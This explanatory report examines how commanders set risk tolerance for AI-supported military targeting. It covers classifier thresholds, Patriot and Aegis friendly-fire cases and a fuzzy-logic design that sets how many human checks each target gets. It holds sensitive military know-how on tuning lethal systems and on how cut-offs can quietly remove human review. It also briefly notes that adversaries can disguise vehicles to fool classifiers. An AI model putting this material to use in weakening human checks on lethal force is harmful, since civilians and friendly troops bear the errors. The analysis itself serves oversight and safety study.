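# Commanders' Risk Tolerance in AI-Supported Military Targeting

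## What does it mean to set the risk in AI-supported targeting?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon or other action to it, and checking the result. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, mainly to search images and other sensor data for possible targets, and sometimes to carry out the attack itself. Because the software makes mistakes, a commander who uses it accepts some chance of a harmful error. The commander's risk tolerance is how high a chance he or she will accept in a given mission. Setting the risk means turning that judgement into instructions that the software and the staff who work with it can follow.

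Suppose a commander has two missions. In the first, her artillery supports infantry in a city, where an enemy mortar team fires from streets full of civilians. In the second, the same guns support a tank battle on open ground with almost no civilians for miles. The same AI searches the drone images in both missions. Should people supervise it in the same way?

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, written at the US Army War College in 2022 by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, answered that they should not. A commander may want to be cautious in the city and accept more risk in the open, or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. Part of the reasoning concerns the number of targets. In the counter-insurgency campaigns of the past two decades, US forces mostly pursued individuals or small groups, and preparing one such target could take weeks or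 months. The paper predicts that a war between large armies would produce thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles and weapons that threaten the force directly, and the counter-insurgency routine would be too slow to handle them.

### The targeting cycle and where AI enters

US forces pursue a target in six steps, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe in their joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018): find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the find step, sensors pick up a possible target. Analysts fix it by confirming what it is and exactly where it is, then track it by keeping it under observation and estimating how long it will remain open to attack. Most of the decisions come in the fourth step, which is also called "target". Staff check the object against the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when and how forces may use force), choose a weapon and estimate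 the harm to civilians. Someone then approves or refuses the strike. A unit engages the target, and analysts assess the damage. The steps can overlap. For example, an armed aircraft with good sensors may find and fix a target almost simultaneously.

The Pentagon has updated its targeting doctrine since the 2018 manual and foresees a larger role for AI, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a short Russian item that relays reporting by Bloomberg.

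These six steps also come late in a longer process. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes targeting as a chain of decisions, drawing on NATO doctrine and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. In NATO, the chain starts with political guidance and approved sets of targets, then runs through the commander's objectives and the target lists before anyone assigns a weapon. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do some 85 to 90 percent of the work. People exercise control throughout this chain, so the person who approves a strike inherits many earlier judgements about what counts as a target.

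How much time staff have depends on whether they planned for the target. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-60* (2023) divides planned targets into scheduled targets, which a unit will attack at a set time, and on-call targets, for which the action is ready but no time is set. Targets of opportunity turn up during the operation itself. Staff knew that some of these existed but had planned no action against them, and did not expect the others at all. Lowrance and colleagues note that planning usually happens one to four days ahead, and that a tank can move a long way in that time. They therefore expect that in a large war more targets will have to go through the hurried process instead of the planned one. *JP 3-60* applies the same standards of diligence to planned targets and targets of opportunity, though staff may know less about a target of opportunity before they attack it. The pressure to let software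 proceed unchecked is thus greatest for targets of opportunity, the ones staff may know least about.

AI can help with most steps of the cycle. In Lowrance and colleagues' scheme, it scans sensor feeds and alerts analysts during the find, fix and track steps. Later it proposes the best weapon for the target and estimates whether the strike would endanger civilians, friendly troops or aircraft. A person still gives the final authorisation for each strike.

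They want to shorten the queue of possible targets waiting for analysts to review them. Software working on satellite data could produce thousands of possible targets in seconds. If it produces 3,000, and ten analysts each take one minute per target, the last target waits about five hours.

AI-supported targeting is already in use. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work with 20 people that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command held licences for the system, and press reports credit it with helping to sustain the fast pace of strikes in Operation Epic Fury.

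### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets or strikes for a person to decide on. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that autonomous weapons are used only in executing a mission, while decision-support systems can be used in nearly every phase, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage.

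For a commander thinking about risk, the important difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system is how a mistake leads to a death. If an autonomous weapon identifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks that civilian unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Most precautions for an autonomous weapon therefore have to come before launch, as limits on what it may attack, for how long and over what area, though an operator may also have a switch to halt it. For a decision-support system, preventing harm depends heavily on whether the people who receive its output can and do challenge it.

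The line between the two classes is not firm. Blanchard and Bruun point to the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, an operator decides to fire at the selected target, and in automatic mode, the system fires by itself, so one battery can belong to either class depending on how its crew has set it. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes similar disagreement over the term in the American debate. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), argues that the software which combines sensor feeds and selects targets is now part of the weapon. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days. The January 2023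 version, as the U.S. Department of Defense summarised it, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not specify what those levels are.

The label matters less to our commander than who can still stop the strike if a detection is wrong, and how long they have to do so.

### One vehicle on a road

A drone camera films a road at the edge of a town, and the software draws a box around a vehicle. It does this with a classifier, a program trained on labelled images to sort objects into types. The classifier gives each type a number between 0 and 1 for the vehicle in the box, and the numbers add up to 1. The US Army War College's *Trusting AI* (2023) gives the example of an output of 80 percent tank and 10 percent school bus. The 0.80 is the confidence score for "tank". Only testing can show whether vehicles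 with that score are actually tanks four times in five.

The threshold comes next. It is the score above which the system acts, or passes a target on without a human check. A decision-support system with a threshold of 0.75 sends our vehicle straight to the next step, but with a threshold of 0.90 it sends the vehicle to an analyst first. An autonomous weapon would attack the vehicle at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.90.

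An AI targeting system can produce a false positive, such as identifying a school bus as a tank, or a false negative, such as missing a real tank. According to the War College paper, a classifier trained only on pictures of tanks in the desert will probably err on a tank half covered in snow. The enemy can also cause such errors on purpose by altering a tank's appearance until the software classifies it as a truck.

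Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A higher threshold lets fewer buses through and holds back more tanks. What happens to those tanks depends on the kind of system. Under a threshold of 0.90, an autonomous weapon lets a real tank with a score of 0.80 drive on, which is a false negative. A decision-support system puts the same tank in the analysts' queue, which at first only takes up an analyst's time. If the queue is long enough, though, the tank will be gone before anyone looks, and the result is much the same. When the software raises no alert for a tank, no analyst receives a cue to look for it, and the only remedy Lowrance and colleagues see is for people to spot-check the raw images.

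Suppose a second vehicle also scores 0.80 for "tank", like the possible school bus in the example, but its remaining 0.20 is spread over various army trucks. Any threshold on the tank score treats the two vehicles alike, even though a mistake about the first may kill a busload of children and a mistake about the second destroys an army truck. The US Army War College authors therefore suggest that a visible score for "school bus" should prompt extra scrutiny even when the tank score meets the commander's threshold. They concede that the resources available for a given system may not be enough to obtain data good enough to recognise protected objects as well as targets.

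### Risk to whom?

So far "risk" has meant the chance of a wrong identification. But a commander worries about the harm that follows, which can fall on civilians, her own troops or the mission. For urgent, fleeting targets, *JP 3-60* describes the commander weighing the danger that a strike poses to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of not striking, which includes mission failure and harm to friendly forces. Her own troops are at risk either way, because a hasty strike may hit them and the enemy may hit them if she waits.

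In the tank battle, reducing one of these risks can increase another. The side that sees the other and fires first usually survives a tank fight, as Breaking Defense (2020) reported in an article on ATLAS, a US Army project to speed up gunnery with AI. If our commander adds a second human check to every detection, and the check takes twenty seconds, her guns will hit fewer farm tractors, but an enemy tank that has already spotted her crews will have twenty more seconds to shoot. On ground with almost no civilians, the check slightly reduces the risk to civilians and may greatly increase the risk to her own people.

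If she drops that check in the city, the infantry under mortar fire get help sooner, but the people in the surrounding streets suffer the consequences of any mistake. The mission may suffer too, since *JP 3-60* treats civilian harm as a source of risk to the mission and to wider strategy.

Each kind of error can harm more than one group. A false positive can be a friendly vehicle, and a false negative can be a rocket launcher that goes on to shell a town and kill civilians. Some measures, such as a better camera or training images from the right season, can reduce both errors. The trade-off between them applies to a system as it stands on the day, when the commander can change how people use it but has no time to improve it.

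The description "risk tolerant" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which risk. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun accepts a greater chance of misidentification because she is unwilling to lose her troops.

### Where, how sure, and how many checks

Under existing US doctrine (*JP 3-60*), the joint force commander should express their risk tolerance clearly enough for commanders on the scene to understand the intent when they have to act quickly. Those commanders can interpret a phrase such as "be careful near the market", but software needs something more definite. A commander might specify at least three different things.

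A commander can limit where and when the system may be used, and against what. Commanders set such limits long before AI. The U.S. Army manual lists restrictions such as not striking in daytime, using only a certain weapon, or taking account of nearby protected sites. Blanchard and Bruun describe similar limits on area, duration and target type for autonomous weapons. These limits change what is likely to be present when the classifier makes an error, but not how error-prone it is.

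She can also set the threshold, which is the minimum confidence score the system must reach. Lowrance and colleagues doubt that commanders should have to set it themselves, because the link between a classifier's score and the risk a commander means to accept is not intuitive.

The remaining choice is how many steps a person must check. At one extreme in the War College scheme, a person verifies the output of every AI-driven step before the process continues. At the other, nobody checks any output until the final authorisation. Under the scheme, the commander would turn a knob to show her risk tolerance, and a controller would work out the number of checks for each target.

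Much confusion in discussions of AI targeting comes from mixing up these three, which have different effects. Suppose the classifier gives the school bus a tank score of 0.97. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 would not protect the children on board, because the score is still above it. A second person looking at the picture might save them. An order that keeps the system off that road during school hours would save them whatever the score and whoever is looking.

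Public assurances often concern only one of the three. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote, in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This statement is about final authorisation, and it would be true whether analysts had examined the target at every step or an officer first saw it at the very end, with a strike already prepared. It does not specify the threshold or where the system may operate.

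Specialists also use "risk tolerance" inconsistently. In its example of the tank and the bus, the US Army War College study describes a target probability that lies within the commander's risk tolerance, as if the tolerance were itself a threshold. Elsewhere in the study, the tolerance helps determine how much of the process people must verify. A commander who asks for less risk would get different results under these two readings. Under the first, the system accepts fewer vehicles as targets. Under the second, it may put forward just as many, but more of them wait for an analyst, and in the tank battle that wait could be the more dangerous outcome for her crews.

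## How did commanders control automatic weapons before AI?

Air-defence commanders dealt with both meanings of "risk tolerance" decades ago, and they give a separate order for each. One order sets how sure a crew must be of an aircraft's identity before firing. The other sets whether the crew needs permission from a higher headquarters. Commanders have to decide both before an attack begins, because attacking aircraft and missiles leave little time for discussion and friendly aircraft and airliners use the same sky.

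### Hold, tight and free

The order about identifying targets is called the weapons control status. *FM 3-01* (2020), the U.S. Army's air-defence manual, defines three statuses. Under "weapons hold", the most restrictive, a unit may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it to. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

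Weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat unidentified aircraft. Suppose twenty of these cross a battery's sector in one night, and two are enemy bombers. Under weapons tight, the battery lets all twenty pass, and the bombers reach their targets. Under weapons free, the same crew and radar may shoot at all twenty, including the eighteen that are friendly or civilian. Before declaring a sector free, a commander would therefore want to keep friendly aircraft out of it, or have reason to think that a single bomber getting through would be a disaster.

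The area air defence commander, usually the head of the joint force's air component, declares the status for a particular area and time. It can apply to one weapon system, one volume of airspace or one type of aircraft, so a battery could be "weapons free" against drones and "weapons tight" against aeroplanes. U.S. Air Force doctrine allows commanders to delegate this authority to the tactical level.

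Permission to fire is a separate matter. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement. The Army manual recommends this to keep the chance of hitting friendly aircraft low. Under decentralised control, headquarters monitors units and steps in only by exception, so that they can hit hostile aircraft as soon as the aircraft come within range. A unit that loses all contact with its headquarters moves to "autonomous operations", in which its own commander decides whether to fire, within the last orders received. "Autonomous" here means that the unit is acting alone, whether or not its weapon fires by itself. The right of self-defence applies under every status and form of control, an exception that mattered a great deal in 2003.

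### Rules written before the ship sails

Software needs explicit criteria in place of an order like "weapons tight", which a crew can interpret. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, describes how operators set these criteria on ships with Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missile launchers. Before a deployment, the operators study the likely threats in the region and write a set of if-then rules, called doctrine statements. The rules refer to a radar contact's position, speed, course and height, and to its answer to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. A simple rule might make Aegis treat a contact as a hostile missile if it is flying low and fast towards the ship and gives no friendly reply. The operators should revise the rules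 when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

The crew thus builds much of its judgement about risk into the system in advance, when there is still time to argue about it. Once the rules are loaded, Aegis can go from detection to launch without human action, but the Navy does not normally let it. A key-operated switch disables the launchers, and the combat systems operators whom Montgomery interviewed regarded the decision to use lethal force as the captain's. They also distrusted the automatic mode because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact, and because they knew that weather and coastal clutter can make a radar show false contacts or miss real ones.

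Montgomery thinks the Navy relies too much on this human break. The paper opens with a fictional attack in which supersonic missiles hit a destroyer less than five seconds after its crew is called to battle stations. It also discusses the cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian speedboats in July 1988 when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis computers had correctly recorded the airliner's civilian code and steady climb, but the crew attributed a military code to it and mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire within about three minutes and forty seconds of first hearing of a possible threat. The crew of a nearby frigate with a less advanced radar identified the same aircraft as an airliner.

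The *Vincennes* case is good evidence that a captain's approval is only as reliable as the information he receives. It is weaker evidence for letting Aegis fire by itself, because what Aegis would have done depends on the rules the crew had loaded.

In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American Super Hornets returning to their carrier. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and someone had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". One missile hit its target after the two aviators had ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet. The data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours, and the IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. After the first report of an engagement, the officer in charge of the watch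 gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. In its own summary, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the Navy blames poor joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Marine Corps Times does not report which mode Aegis was in, so the case is better evidence about identification than about automation.

Militaries still bring down friendly aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in December.

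### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's ground-based Patriot system gives its crew a starker choice than Aegis does. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted Safeguard's logic. Hawley observes that risk tolerance is very high in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic, where objects are much easier to misidentify. By reusing the logic, the engineers also adopted a judgement about acceptable risk that was made for a different mission.

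The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to it against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and too complicated for an operator to handle each step. The Army was very pleased with the result. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against routine use of the automatic mode, without success. His main complaint is that the mode is nearly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence what the system does next.

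### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how a Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, killing both airmen. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly towards it. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

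If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to contact their battalion through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all Coalition aircraft used.

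The board of inquiry also criticised the classification rule. Engineers had written it to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land matched it. The board thought the rule should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The rule was in effect a very permissive setting, chosen long before the crew arrived in Kuwait. A stricter weapons control status would probably not have saved the Tornado, since even weapons hold permits firing in self-defence.

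In response, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This would give them a second look at each target.

It failed on 2 April when, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The director did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Near the expected meeting point, the interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its 30-year-old pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

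NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official inquiry instead found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. If the batteries were tracking the jet, better identification might have saved White. But if they were tracking nothing at all, as Hawley believes, the launcher order was the last safeguard, and the officer who gave it did not realise that it was an order to fire.

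An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the pilot's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, did not blame the crews either.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. In the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries had possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The two shootings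 of friendly aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, instead calculates the rate per engagement. Two of the eleven engagements by US units, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Both rates are correct, but a commander who heard only the first might leave the system in automatic, while one who heard only the second would probably switch it off.

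After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request authorisation, so the order in effect took Patriot out of use, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

### What Hawley learned about supervision

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, along with better IFF and better sharing of the air picture. Hawley agreed about control, but doubted that giving a crew the authority to exercise it would make them able to. The general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre had asked him how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that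 when it fails they are slow to notice and take over.

Training made this worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the training courses did not include this finding. In Hawley's view, these gaps in training led to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

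Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automatic weapon. The rules for such systems have long required "positive human control", but he found that users would claim to meet the requirement with little more than a person sitting at the console. If he is right, a commander who orders a human check may get much less protection than she thinks, and the equipment has no indicator that would show this.

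He asks for users who accept that the system can be wrong, long practice on difficult cases, and a development process in which engineers can still change the design after watching people use it. After 2003, the Army added oversight to the firing process and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

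Hawley wants to keep the automatic mode, because a crew that insists on approving every shot could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. In that situation, trusting the system too little is as dangerous as trusting it too much. He also acknowledges that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make with a given system but not how many or when, which is what a commander choosing a setting most needs to know.

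### The risk matrix

Armies also use a general method, the risk matrix, to record how much risk a commander accepts in everything from river crossings to flying. The U.S. Army's airspace manual, *FM 3-52*, includes a sample. Staff list a mission's hazards and rate each one for probability and severity. A grid combines the two ratings into a risk level, from low to extremely high. The staff then plan precautions and rate the remaining risk. The higher that risk is, the more senior the officer who has to accept it.

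The grid is quick and forces someone to take responsibility, but it is crude. Suppose a staff calls one to ten deaths "critical" and more than ten "catastrophic", and calls any probability between 1 and 10 percent "seldom". A 9 percent chance of nine deaths (0.81 expected deaths) is then seldom and critical, while a 2 percent chance of eleven deaths (0.22 expected deaths) is seldom and catastrophic. The second risk gets the higher rating although its expected loss is about a quarter as large. One can defend giving large disasters more weight than their expected deaths imply, but it is hard to defend so large a jump between nine deaths and eleven.

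Rating hazards separately also hides how they add up. A 2 percent chance of a fatal error may look acceptable for one mission, but over thirty independent missions the chance of at least one is about 45 percent. Different hazards can combine too. The *Gettysburg* had a failing data link, unreliable IFF and a crew that had trained too little with the carrier's aircraft, and each might have seemed tolerable alone. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the "total risk accumulated" in the strike group, as Marine Corps Times reports.

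A severity rating does not necessarily show who would be harmed, so the deaths of ten soldiers can get the same rating as the deaths of ten bystanders.

### From written rules to trained software

Aegis and Patriot in 2003 ran on rules that people had written. Montgomery counts both as a narrow form of AI, but under a definition broad enough to include rule-based software. After the Tornado was lost, investigators could identify the classification rule that had failed and explain how it should have been narrower. Engineers could then narrow the rule and check that the same descent no longer matched it. A classifier that has learned from thousands of labelled pictures has no such rule to correct. Its developers can retrain it with better examples, but they have to test it again to find out whether the error is gone and whether new ones have appeared.

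The older systems' targets were also easier to identify. A ballistic missile has a distinctive flight path, and the U.S. Army manual recommends basing the rules of engagement for ballistic missiles on that path. Aircraft are harder to identify, partly because both sides may fly the same type. A vehicle in a city street is harder still, since it may be half hidden and its purpose may not be visible. Patriot's record is therefore a poor guide to how often an image classifier will be wrong.

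The history of these weapons is a useful guide to how people will handle AI targeting systems. The tactical director made the mistake on 2 April because the combined effect of two settings, launcher status and firing mode, was unclear to the person giving the order. A commander could similarly misunderstand how a threshold and the number of human checks work together. Written rules did not prevent this kind of confusion among Montgomery's Aegis operators. An army that takes a classifier trained in one campaign into another also repeats what Patriot's engineers did when they reused logic from Safeguard. The engineers, however, could have read the rules to find their assumptions, which an army cannot do with a trained classifier.

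## How would a risk setting for an AI targeting system work?

The design by Lowrance and colleagues adds a short list of written rules, which anyone can read, to the existing trained classifier, whose workings are opaque. The rules determine how much of the software's work people must check before an officer decides whether to strike. They take account of how much risk the commander will accept, and they do not identify targets themselves.

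*Trusting AI*, the 2023 US Army War College monograph, develops the design. It grew out of two years of watching XVIII Airborne Corps test AI in exercises. During an early exercise in 2020, the corps commander, Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, asked, "How do I trust this system?" The corps was using AI mainly to search images, and it kept people at the critical points to make all the decisions. The design is a proposal for when fewer human checks would be enough.

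### Why not a simple threshold?

In a large war, AI could find thousands of possible targets at once, and analysts who had to recheck every one would fall hours behind. The easiest remedy would be to recheck only the targets with confidence scores below a fixed threshold, but Lowrance and colleagues consider this too rigid. If the threshold is too high, the queue fills up again, and if it is too low, more misidentified objects go through uncorrected.

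The commander could adjust the threshold for each mission, but she would still have to express risk as a classifier score, and a system with only one input can respond only in simple ways. Lowrance and colleagues therefore propose a separate control for risk tolerance and a program called the controller that combines the commander's setting with the score. They based the design on driver assistance in cars, where software does much of the driving and a person takes over when the system's confidence drops.

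### The knob

The commander sets her risk tolerance with a knob that turns smoothly from low to high. In the paper's example, it runs from 0 to 100. At a low setting, she is less willing to accept risk, so people check more.

Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to keep the same risk setting for some time, while the confidence score changes with every detection. Two vehicles detected in the same minute can therefore get different amounts of checking under the same setting.

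The setting has no unit. A value of 33 is less cautious than 20 and more cautious than 50, but it does not mean a 33 percent chance of error or any particular number of mistakes per day. Its practical effect depends entirely on the rules behind it.

Settings on some existing software are easier to interpret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for places that a strike might harm. Users choose the radius of the search, the lists of places to compare, and how many checks to run during the targeting process. A commander who sets a radius of 500 metres knows how large an area the tool will search. The tool always includes the No Strike List, which covers certain civilian facilities around the world. The checks are database searches, not human checks, and their reliability depends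 on the lists.

### Fuzzy sets and nine rules

The controller uses fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules with words such as "low" and "high" while calculating with numbers. Lowrance had already used fuzzy logic to control radio power in wireless networks.

With ordinary categories, a setting of 32 might count as "low" and 34 as "moderate", so a small turn of the knob would sharply change the result. Fuzzy sets let a number belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, 33 is half "low" and half "moderate", and 66 is half "moderate" and half "high". The controller converts the confidence score to a scale of 0 to 100 and treats it the same way. These shares measure how far a number belongs to each category, so a setting that is half "low" does not mean that the commander has an even chance of being cautious.

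A human designer decides where the categories overlap. In another of the paper's examples, a confidence score of 80 percent counts as 85 percent "high" and 15 percent "moderate", but a different designer could define the categories so that 80 percent is fully "high".

Tolerance and confidence each have three categories, which makes nine combinations, and each combination has an if-then rule. For example, if confidence and tolerance are both low, human involvement is maximum. Lowrance and colleagues spell out three of the rules in words and show all nine in a colour chart. In the table below, the three rules in ordinary type are theirs, and the six in italics are illustrative.

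| | Low tolerance | Moderate tolerance | High tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low confidence** | Maximum | *Maximum* | *Moderate* |
| **Moderate confidence** | *Maximum* | Moderate | *Moderate* |
| **High confidence** | *Moderate* | *Moderate* | Minimum |

### What people check at each level

Under maximum involvement, people verify every step. For our vehicle on the road, they confirm that it is a tank, confirm the choice of weapon, and confirm that the strike is unlikely to hurt civilians, friendly troops or aircraft. An officer then decides whether to authorise the strike.

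Under minimum involvement, the software does all of this by itself until the final authorisation. The officer at that stage, such as a targeting officer, reviews the information and the software's recommendations, and may be the first person to look at the target.

Moderate involvement works like minimum involvement, except that the target has to pass two tests. In *Trusting AI*'s example, the classifier's confidence must exceed 95 percent, and the estimated likelihood of unintended consequences must be below 5 percent. If the target fails either test, a person has to inspect the software's output.

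In the monograph, the commander sets these two thresholds, so a commander using the full design would have to set a knob and two raw thresholds. This is in tension with the argument for the knob, which was that commanders cannot easily relate risk to a confidence score.

The 5 percent test also ignores how bad the harm would be. A 4 percent chance of hitting a crowded school would pass, while a 6 percent chance of destroying an empty shed would go to a person. A staff could use a separate limit for each kind of harm, but then the commander would have more numbers to choose.

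### A worked example

Suppose our commander sets the knob to 33 and the classifier reports a tank with a confidence of 66. Her tolerance is half "low" and half "moderate", and the confidence is half "moderate" and half "high". Four of the nine rules therefore apply.

The controller calculates how strongly each rule applies by multiplying the two shares. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, for all four. It also needs a number for each level of involvement, and the paper suggests 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. The controller then takes the average of the four results, weighted by how strongly each rule applies. With the table above, the calculation is:

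- moderate confidence, moderate tolerance: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125
- high confidence, moderate tolerance: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125
- moderate confidence, low tolerance: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- high confidence, low tolerance: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

The weights add up to 1, so the total of 0.625 is already the average. An output below 0.25 means minimum involvement, above 0.75 maximum, and anything else moderate. This target gets moderate involvement, and because 66 is well below the 95 percent threshold, a person has to look at it.

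Rules other than these illustrative ones would also give this target a moderate output, between 0.25 and 0.75, as long as the table has moderate involvement in the middle cell and more tolerance or more confidence never leads to more checking.

### How one rule can change the outcome

Suppose the enemy is about to overrun her troops, and the commander turns the knob all the way up, so that her tolerance is fully "high". The classifier finds another vehicle with a confidence of 66, so only two rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5. The rule for high confidence and high tolerance sets involvement to the minimum, which adds nothing to the total. The total therefore depends only on the rule for moderate confidence and high tolerance.

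If that rule is "moderate", as in the table, the output is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. This is exactly on the boundary and counts as moderate, so the vehicle fails the 95 percent test and a person inspects it. If the rule is "minimum", the output is 0, and nobody inspects the vehicle before the final authorisation.

Either rule is defensible. The commander has asked for as much speed as the system can give, which favours "minimum", but an analyst's second look is most likely to be useful when the score is middling, which is a reason to choose "moderate". The choice depends on how much danger to bystanders is acceptable in order to save time for the troops. In this design, a programmer makes that judgement when filling in the table, and the commander may never know that there was a choice. Engineers had also made a judgement about risk, long before the mission, when they set the rule that led a Patriot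 crew to mistake a Tornado for a missile.

With the knob fully up and the table as printed, every target scoring above 66 gets minimum involvement. If the programmer changes only that one cell to "minimum", the cut-off drops to 33, so the change affects every target scoring above 33 and up to 66, not just vehicles that score exactly 66.

*Trusting AI* includes a sample model card (a data sheet describing what a classifier can do) for software that identifies tracked vehicles. The software labels an object only if its confidence is at least 45 percent. Under the more permissive table, every vehicle it labelled would therefore go to the authorising officer without a prior human check.

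Nine rules fit on one sheet of paper, so a commander could read and approve them before the mission, much as Aegis operators write their doctrine statements before a deployment. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that designers could add inputs, such as the choice of weapon and the likelihood of hitting civilians or friendly forces, but this would make the rules harder to review. With three categories for each input, three inputs need 27 rules and four need 81.

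### Hidden cut-offs

Lowrance and colleagues chose fuzzy logic partly because it responds smoothly near the boundaries between categories. But the staff still have to follow one of three procedures, so the final output still has sharp boundaries.

If the designer counts a confidence of 90 as fully "high", the output for a vehicle with that score is 0.25 with the knob at 66 and the table as printed. The vehicle gets moderate involvement and fails the 95 percent test, so a person looks at it. With the knob at 67, the output is slightly below 0.25, and nobody looks at the vehicle until the end. A one-point change in the knob therefore removes this human check for every vehicle with that score.

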